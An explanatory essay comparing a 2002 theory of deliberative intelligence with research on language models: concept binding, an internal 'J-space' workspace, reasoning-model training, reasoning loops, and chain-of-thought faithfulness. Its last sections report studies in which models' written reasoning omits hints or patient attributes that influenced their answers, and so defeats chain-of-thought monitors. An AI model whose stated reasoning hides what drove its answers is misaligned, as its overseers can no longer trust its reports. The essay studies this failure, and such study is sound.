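In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain how people combine ideas. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system has this property by design, because the same rule builds both sentences from the same parts, whereas a network might learn one sentence and not the other. They allowed that someone could build a systematic network, but thought it would just be a way of running a symbolic system.

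Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied in 2023 by training a small transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each language, it saw a few examples and then had to interpret a new combination of words. For instance, if "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The network got a little over 80% correct, about the same as people, and made some of the same mistakes. It still failed on sentences longer or more complex than those in its training.

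Lake and Baroni's experiment shows that a network can learn to combine words systematically without built-in symbols. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted systematicity to follow from the design of the mind, because the network's systematicity came from the choice of training tasks.

### Keeping track of what belongs to what

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models connect a thing with its property by giving both the same tag, called a binding ID. In the example with the lamp and the cup, the vectors for "lamp" and "red" would both contain tag 1, and those for "cup" and "blue" would both contain tag 2. To answer a question about the lamp's colour, the model would look for a colour with tag 1.

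To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the stored vectors of two properties. The model still matched each property with its original owner, because the tag had moved with the property. When they changed only the tags, the model's answers changed to match.

Later work found that tags based on order are only part of the explanation. Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Bob loves. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a model can retrieve the answer using the position of the pair in the list, the link between Bob and his food, or a direct pointer to "jam". Position works well near the beginning and end of a long list but is imprecise in the middle, where the other two clues compensate. The same mixture appeared in nine models and ten kinds of task.

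These mechanisms apply a concept to the right target, but a model could use them to attach "triangular" to "light bulb" without working out what such a bulb would look like.

Image generators have to produce the result, so their mistakes are easier to see. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, includes prompts for two objects in different and often unusual colours, and uses an object detector to check the pictures. Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open generator of that year, got both colours right less than a quarter of the time. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator did so more than 60% of the time. Binding had improved but was still unreliable, although the detector probably caused some of the recorded errors. These prompts are easier than Yudkowsky's example in one respect, because a generator can paint an apple black without changing what "black" means, but has to turn a flat triangle into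 something solid to draw the bulb.

### Inference before a word appears

A model can also combine concepts in several steps before it writes anything. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

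They also found planning in verse. At the line break before the second line of a couplet, the model had active features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the line before the model reached the end of it.

Some of the features also worked across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used many of the same features to represent smallness and opposites, and other features to select the language of the answer.

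The tracing method takes the attention pattern as given. It can show that information about Texas reached the last position, but not why an attention head moved it there. Models bind properties to objects largely through attention patterns, so the method leaves out much of what a theory of thoughts has to explain.

### Finding the J-space

A network might combine concepts without anything like imagery if it had separate machinery for each combination. The theory instead requires a common place where different processes can read and change the same contents. Neuroscientists have a similar idea, the global workspace, in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once.

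In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they had found something similar in Claude. They began by looking for contents that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation vector h would affect the vectors after the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

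J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a table showing how much each entry of the final vector changes, on average, for a small change in each entry of h. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying h by J, then by the network's final matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary (leaving out some rescaling). The highest-scoring tokens are those that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

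This method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction to each token at each layer. The J-space consists of sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses these contents, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's. Suppose that the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A vector with 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and something unrelated in the third entry is

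5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (5.6, 0.8, 2)

Exchanging the two strengths gives

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2)

and leaves the unrelated part alone.

### What the swaps changed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

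A swap could also change a plan. Sonnet was about to end a couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light", which also changed the word before the rhyme.

They then tested whether any representation of the same concept would work as well as the one in the J-space. They made a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part, which was much smaller, changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space contents fixed, so most of the outside part's effect seems to pass through the J-space.

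Another experiment comes close to testing systematicity inside the network. Swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. The answers about its capital, language and continent all changed as expected. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures mostly involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space before the swap. The network might handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it might represent them there by directions that the lens doesn't detect.

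Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Character counting showed a similar division. When a model only had to break lines at the right width, the count did not appear in the J-space, and a swap there did not move the break. When the model had to report the length of a line, the count did appear there, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of the number, a swap changed the answer from F to S. The model can therefore use the result of its character counter for other tasks, which Yudkowsky had not expected of a built-in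 counter.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments.

### Whether it is one workspace

Anthropic published responses from outside experts with the study. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accepted that the models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with. They were less sure that the set forms a single stream whose contents affect one another and share the same mechanisms. The lens selects directions that have large effects on later output, so it is less surprising that many parts of the network respond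 to them. Arithmetic and creative writing, for example, might use such directions in separate ways. This is a serious objection for the 2002 theory, which requires thoughts to come together in the same imagery.

Some evidence suggests that concepts do come together in an internal workspace. *Verbalizable Representations* identified attention heads that copy J-space contents between positions unusually faithfully. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model could report a concept the researchers had planted from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues found this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space.

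Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, questioned whether networks always take two steps to answer two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a network might add a general direction for "French" to one for "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. Swapping France for China inside the network could then change the answer just because the directions for France and Paris overlap. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the two steps do happen in sequence, and Nanda found this persuasive.

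Nanda's own team got mixed results with an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several of the main findings, some only weakly, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspected that these questions were too easy and the other failures came from mistakes by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model. He still considered the existence of a working memory for intermediate results well established.

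The Anthropic researchers also acknowledge that the lens lists words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they fit together. It would give the same list for a red lamp and a blue cup as for a blue lamp and a red cup. Binding research shows how models can match things with their properties, and the J-space study shows that many processes can use the same concept. Neither shows a single structure, like a thought in DGI, that holds these matches and can be used by many processes.

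### The J-space and mental imagery

The brain can sustain a mental image with loops of activity while a person keeps thinking about it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, consider transformers' lack of such loops a key difference from the brain. A transformer instead stores the vectors from earlier positions and can look them up again. J-space contents often continue from one position to the next. When a model reads a list of animals, animal words remain active until the topic changes, and a single colour word displaces most of them. When the words are unrelated, only about six of those already read are present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

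A transformer also cannot revise an earlier vector, because attention only carries information forward. If a text describes a lemon and then says it is red, the vectors for the description do not change, so the network has to combine the lemon and the colour at a later position. In DGI, the thought changes the existing image of the lemon.

Transformers have a partial counterpart to the feedback from imagery to thought. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Each later step used the previous result, but no layer can send its result back to an earlier one, so the chain has to end within the remaining layers unless the model writes something down and reads it again.

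In the theory, questions also arise in imagery when something does not fit. Nanda's team may have found an example of this in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous, sometimes just before "song" or "poem". When the team steered the model away from them, it recognised fewer puns and rhymes. One of the test sentences was "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana", which Yudkowsky also uses as an example of a clash of meaning. The work is preliminary, and the tokens might be a sign of confusion rather than a step towards resolving it.

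The last point of comparison is the unseen red object that costs $1,000, where "red" has to be held until there is an object to apply it to. Models can also hold a concept that is unrelated to the current text. When Sonnet was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space. Early evidence also suggests that the J-space helps models retain information across intervening words. Anthropic's researchers gave a model sequences in which the first word determined the last (for example, "violin" determined "river"). Removing J-space contents impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

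To hold "red" for a particular unseen object, the model must also keep the colour attached to that object and use it once a later sentence reveals what the object is. Binding IDs could attach the colour, since a model can tag an object without knowing what it looks like. Researchers could test this by changing the tag before the object is identified and checking whether the model then assigns the colour to something else.

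## Deliberation compared with reasoning models

Yudkowsky wanted trains of thought to arise without a fixed procedure written by programmers. Reasoning models now write what look like trains of thought, and nobody programmed the steps. Developers first prompted language models to do this, and later trained them to.

### From a prompt to a trained skill

In 2022, groups led by Jason Wei and Takeshi Kojima showed that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei's group put a few worked examples in the prompt, and Kojima's added "Let's think step by step". The technique leaves the weights unchanged, but each written step becomes input for another pass through all the layers. For example, a model multiplying 17 × 24 can write down 340 and 68 and then only has to add them.

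OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, but OpenAI published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero is the most useful for this comparison, because DeepSeek gave it no examples of human reasoning to imitate when training it to reason.

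### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which had not yet been through this kind of training. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer. Each training step went as follows.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. Fixed rules scored the answers. A mathematical result had to match the known one, and a program had to pass tests. An answer also earned a reward for keeping to the template.
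3. The training program compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question:

   A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

4. It then made the tokens of answers with a positive A more probable and those of answers with a negative A less probable, within limits that kept the model from changing too fast.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.58. A correct answer to a hard question therefore counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong.

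Every token in an answer shares the same A, so a pointless detour in a correct answer becomes more probable too. Over many answers, useful steps gain probability only because they occur more often in correct ones. DeepSeek did not use a second network to judge the reasoning, because models trained with such a judge tend to get higher scores from it without reasoning better.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length.

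### What became of the "aha moment"

Partway through training, R1-Zero stopped in the middle of some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait" and that this was an "aha moment", and went back to the original equation. The word "wait" had suddenly become more common in its chains of thought. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning strategies that nobody taught the model.

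But the base model already showed such behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha", "wait" and offers to verify the problem in its answers. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that, at various points in their original training, they could recognise the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reported that a small Qwen model reflected on its own work before any reasoning training, but far less often than a version trained on R1's output.

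The "aha moment" was probably an existing habit becoming common, although some evidence suggests the habit was new. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking or backtracking early in reinforcement learning and much more later. However, a rare habit is easy to miss. If a base model reconsiders in one answer out of 200, a sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of containing no example. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that a report of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter model omitted how often the base model already used the relevant words. It also cites many findings that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a base model can already do, although long training may add new solutions.

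*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero reflected more than its base model, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Hard questions may prompt more reflection, so this comparison could understate any benefit of reflection.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), offer better evidence that such habits help. They studied verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the starting point). After a small amount of extra training in these habits, models that had lacked them improved substantially under reinforcement learning. Because the researchers introduced the habits themselves, they could conclude that the habits were a cause of the improvement. They expected that other tasks, such as creative writing, might need different habits.

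Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement is useful only once there is some intelligence to apply. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since it can strengthen a useful step only if the model sometimes produces that step.

### A trace in both vocabularies

Suppose a reasoning model has to count the two-digit numbers divisible by 3 or 5. The table describes an invented chain of thought for this problem, first in the terms researchers use for reasoning models and then in DGI's terms.

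| Text | Reasoning model | DGI |
|---|---|---|
| "Count the multiples of 3, then those of 5." | Setting subgoals | A goal leads to subgoals |
| "There are 30 and 18, so 48." | Calculation | A thought changes the imagery |
| "Wait, did I count 15 twice?" | Reflection | A sequitur suggests a question |
| "Yes, and also 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90." | Verification | A thought resonates with the question |
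| "So 48 is too many. Subtract 6 to get 42." | Backtracking | A conflict diverts the train of thought |
| "From 10 to 19 I get 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is right." | Verification | A prediction meets a test case |

In both DGI and reasoning models, the next thought comes from the present state of the work. A reasoning model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, which serves the same function as a sequitur in DGI. But DGI keeps sequiturs separate from what the mind has learned, while a transformer learns forms of thought and facts together in the same weights.

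Yudkowsky counted something as a question only if it influenced which thoughts arose, so the question about 15 is a good match for question imagery if it affects what comes next. Researchers can test this by replacing the question with another sentence and comparing many continuations of each version. If 90 of 100 continuations reach 42 with the question and only 30 of 100 do with the replacement, the question affects what follows. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of test, among others, and found that sentences that planned or backtracked tended to be the most influential.

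Verification matches less closely. In DGI, a suggestion is tested against the rest of the imagery before it becomes a thought, whereas a reasoning model usually writes a step and then checks it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a large analysis in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming what they had already written and rarely caught an error. Suppressing these checks reduced token use by 20.3%.

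Backtracking lets a train of thought change direction without breaking down, as Yudkowsky wanted. DeepSeek-R1 often marks it with "wait" or "alternatively", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). But a model can also abandon a correct answer. In another study that *Know When to Stop* cites, the model had usually expressed doubts about its approach before abandoning it when longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

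### Where the match fails

In DGI, a mental image can change in ways that conflict with a thought, as when the imagined stack of cans collapses by itself. In a reasoning model's text, a written "48" stands until the model writes something else, and no separate process marks 15 as a number in both lists. The network's internal workspace may supply some of this, but it cannot revise what it stored at earlier positions. When a model runs a program, error messages do flag its mistakes, but they come from software outside the network.

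DGI also separates suggestion from selection. In a transformer, one calculation both proposes the next tokens and ranks them, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token. The network can compare alternatives internally, as the model did when it had several rhymes available before writing a line of verse. But whole trains of thought are mainly selected from outside the network, as when a program takes the most common of R1-Zero's 16 answers.

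Yudkowsky's design and reasoning models differ most in the role of language. Yudkowsky thought an AI might learn language long after it could deliberate. Reasoning models learn language first and get many of their habits of deliberation from human writing. Text also does more for a transformer than inner speech does for people in his account, because it carries results from the last layer back to the first.

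DeepSeek's results slightly support his view that deliberation doesn't need proper sentences. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. But the mixed text still consisted of human words, and the result doesn't show whether those words reflect the computation that produces the answer.

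### The liar paradox and loops

Yudkowsky imagined that an advanced AI would escape the liar paradox by noticing that its thoughts kept repeating and then proving that they would repeat forever. Asking a current model about the paradox is a poor test of this, because its training data contains many explanations. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) used less familiar sets of statements that refer to one another. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true.

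The statements refer to one another in a circle, but there is a solution. A and B must be both true or both false, so C is false. That makes B true, so A is true too.

Bae tested four open models on circular problems with exactly one solution, and on versions of the same problems with the circle removed. On the circular versions, the models wrongly answered "no solution" 31 percentage points more often. When Bae restated the circular problems as plain conditions, without mentioning truth, the models made this mistake less often, although they got fewer answers right. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the mistake. The models seem to have treated circular statements about truth as a sign of contradiction, without the proof that Yudkowsky's AI would have looked for. They were not specialised reasoning models, and the prompt asked for only brief reasoning.

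Models that reason at length can get stuck in loops. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave models 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, kept repeating the same sentences on 10.4% of the problems, compared with 1.7% for its base model. The rate was 44.9% for a small model trained on R1's output, but 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their reasoning modes. Words such as "wait" and "but" became unusually frequent just before the loops began. Reconsidering, which should redirect the reasoning, can thus become part of the loop.

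*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why reasoning models repeat themselves. Suppose a large model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A smaller model learns to imitate it but cannot tell the correct step from four others, so it spreads the 70% over five options. Each gets 14%, and restating the fact, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice. If a program always picks the most probable continuation, the model restates the fact, returns to much the same situation and restates it again. Choosing continuations more randomly reduces loops, but the model still gives the correct step too little probability.

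Pipis and colleagues also describe a small model that reached a contradiction in a counting problem, then several times started again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern in wrong answers to AIME problems from two small models that always picked the most probable token. In 83% of one model's failures and 52% of the other's, the model kept resuming from a step it had already rejected. DGI would keep track of what the contradiction relied on, so that the mind could look for the faulty belief.

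A model's activations often contain information about a loop. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on them that detected 64 to 76% of loops, depending on the model, before the text began to repeat, but it also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal answers. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) found distinctive activations at paragraph breaks when a model was stuck, and called this self-awareness. That term is too strong for this comparison, because a reflective percept in DGI can capture attention and change the train of thought, while information used only by an outside classifier does neither.

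A model may keep looping even after it writes that it is in a loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models on long factual lists. While trying to list the episodes of a television series, the largest model wrote "I am looping" and said it would now give the correct titles, but such attempts could continue for thousands of tokens. The cause may have been a missing fact, but the experiments did not establish this. The guest with the hollow book could leave the question open and think about something else, whereas the model kept returning to a title it could not recall.

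In a smaller Gemma model, Lazaridis and colleagues also switched off components that were active during self-correction. This removed some of the late repetition but caused failures on prompts that had worked before, which suggests that the repetition relies on some of the same components as ordinary checking.

### The dispute over puzzles

Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models have a more general limit. They compared models with and without long chains of thought on puzzles whose size they could control. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy on large ones.

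*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that some puzzles had no solution and that others required more text than the models could produce. It also objected to treating the length of a solution as a measure of its difficulty.

The Tower of Hanoi shows why the length of a solution matters. A player moves a stack of disks one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. If a model got each move right 99.99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete ten disks about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰²³) but 15 disks only about 4% of the time, although the same simple rule solves both.

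The reply weakens the argument that failing the puzzles shows an inability to reason. But a reliable mind would also need to catch its mistakes, or find a better method than writing out every move. The *Comment* therefore proposed letting models give their solutions in other forms, such as a short program that generates all the moves, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out.

By September 2026, the strongest models could do both on some long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it wrote its own planning programs, are hard to reconcile with a general collapse on long problems. However, its success over many moves depended on how much of its earlier thinking the harness gave it access to.

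## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

The written steps of a reasoning model serve as thoughts in DGI's sense only if the later steps and the answer depend on them. Readers often also assume that the chain shows what determined the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 showed that a model's explanation can be wrong. But the model wrote that account after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and could help produce it.

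### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention what has influenced them. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor believed this answer and that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the suggested answer, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 35.5% for the hint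 about an earlier conversation and 79.4% for a hint that described the answer as stolen.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judging was more generous. A second judging method raised one Qwen model's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but both studies found many omissions.

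*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test is too strict, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. A simple hint such as "a professor thinks it's A" also needs no written reasoning to affect the answer, since a model can take it in during one pass through its layers. Omitting the hint is therefore little evidence about whether the steps the model did write were useful.

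### Meaningless steps that help

If the meaning of the steps matters, training a model on irrelevant steps should make it worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. A model trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. A second model also trained on records of A*, a standard search algorithm, exploring each maze square by square, and it solved 79.9%. A third trained on the same kind of records, but each maze was paired with the search of a different maze. It solved 83.3%, although none of its correct solutions came with a valid search.

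When the researchers swapped only some of the records, performance first fell and then recovered as the share grew. They concluded that the steps had to be consistent rather than correct. But these models had never learned a language, and the third had learned from the start that the steps had nothing to do with the maze. A model trained on human writing would probably learn to treat a number in one sentence as relevant to the next. However, Valmeekam and colleagues reported largely similar results when they retrained an ordinary language model on the mazes. So steps can help for reasons unrelated to their meaning, but it doesn't follow that ordinary chains of thought help in this way. *Position* (2025) objects to calling such text a model's thoughts because the name encourages people to assume that a readable chain produced the answer.

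Meaningless text could help by allowing extra computation, since each token gives the network another position at which to work. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave a small transformer lists of digit strings and asked whether any three added up to zero in every column, ignoring the tens. For example, 05, 75 and 30 do, because 0 + 7 + 3 and 5 + 5 + 0 are both 10. The model failed when it had to answer at once, but got every problem right with a row of dots before the answer. At each dot it could add a different pair of strings, and a later layer could look for a third string to complete the sum.

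The model learned this only after training on written chains that split the problem into independent parts, and commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots. Some newer models benefit without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. The researchers also decoded intermediate values from the activations at the filler tokens. In another task, the model had to add a number to a numerical fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. When they replaced the stored vectors at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time.

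### When a model has to write

Filler tokens add positions but no depth, so they suit work that splits into independent parts. A token that records an intermediate result also adds depth, because the model can run that result through all its layers again at the next step.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes ten of them. One pass can complete six steps that depend on each other. A calculation with 20 such steps needs at least four passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results after each of the first three. Acting on a professor's opinion might take a single step. Both bodies of evidence can hold mainly because a model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning if it can process that influence in one pass, but it can't do a long serial calculation without using the text.

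Brauer and colleagues saw the difference inside DeepSeek V3. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used harder hints. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chose mathematics questions that a model had failed all ten times and supplied a hint to the answer. The hints ranged from plain statements to small puzzles, such as adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a Latin phrase. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the hint. METR examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models could not use without writing out steps. Only three had a chain of thought that plausibly left out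 both the steps and any mention of the hint. But METR's unusual prompt, designed to make the models rely on the hints, may also have made them mention the hints more often.

METR counted a chain as faithful in a relaxed sense if it contained every major step, even if it misreported where the steps came from. Given the clue "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, wonder what 16 plus 7 is, and answer 23. The dream is made up, but the written 16 is still part of the reasoning because the model needs it for the next step.

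### Changing a step

Researchers can test more directly whether the answer depends on a step by changing that step. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems.

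They had altered the three kinds of problem in different ways, so they also compared the same type of change across tasks. Changing numbers rarely affected the answers in school arithmetic, but it led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder, multi-step arithmetic. So the answer depends more on the text when the task is difficult for the model, as the argument from depth predicts.

A right answer after an altered step is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or used it and caught the error. Jia and Mu had another language model sort these cases. The share it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of its instructions. The ambiguity matters most for reasoning models, which often check their work. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output passed on fewer errors, but it could have relied less on the text or checked it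 more carefully.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a model reading a finished chain may mainly follow the answer stated in it. Corrupting that statement would then change the model's final answer even if the earlier steps had no effect. Jia and Mu removed the rest of the chain, but some of their alterations only asserted a wrong answer. This objection applies less to their results with altered numbers.

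Even a useful chain of thought can contain steps that don't affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the chain ends, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

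A reader may not be able to tell which steps in a chain of thought affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's effect by having the model finish the chain many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then comparing how often it reaches its original answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, steps 220 and 305 questioned the earlier work in similar words, but only step 305 had a large effect, raising the probability of the final answer by 0.42. The paper also found that larger models and models in a thinking mode did better mainly because they already strongly favoured an answer before the first step. This is evidence that not every long chain is a search that discovers the answer.

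### What a necessary chain can leave out

Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain can omit something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using open models on tasks such as medical diagnosis. They studied monitorability, how accurately an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, in this case from its chain of thought.

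They measured influence by removing one fact about the patient and seeing how often the diagnosis changed. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The patient's sex must then have influenced at least

(0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 40%

of the correct answers. If only 10% of the chains that lead to a correct answer mention this influence, they reveal at most a quarter of the cases.

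Bürger and colleagues used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a written chain of thought, to make sure that the chain was necessary. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

This result is compatible with METR's. A model might need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take account of the patient's age in a single pass. It would need the chain to reach the diagnosis, but not to factor in age. In METR's hard cases, the model needed the text to work out the clue itself. Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become monitorable when the factor of interest takes enough consecutive passes to process, but they haven't tested this yet.

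Written steps can therefore serve the function that thoughts have in DGI without being all of the thinking. They carry results that the network cannot compute in one pass, but other influences act within each pass and may not appear in the text.

### Deliberation without language

Yudkowsky thought an AI could deliberate without sentences, provided its design supplied whatever human thought gets from language. Some neuroscientists think human thought depends on language even less than this suggests. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Brain scans of healthy people also show little activity in the language areas during many such tasks. However,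 most people with aphasia used language for decades before losing it, so their abilities alone don't show that the same kinds of thought could develop without it.

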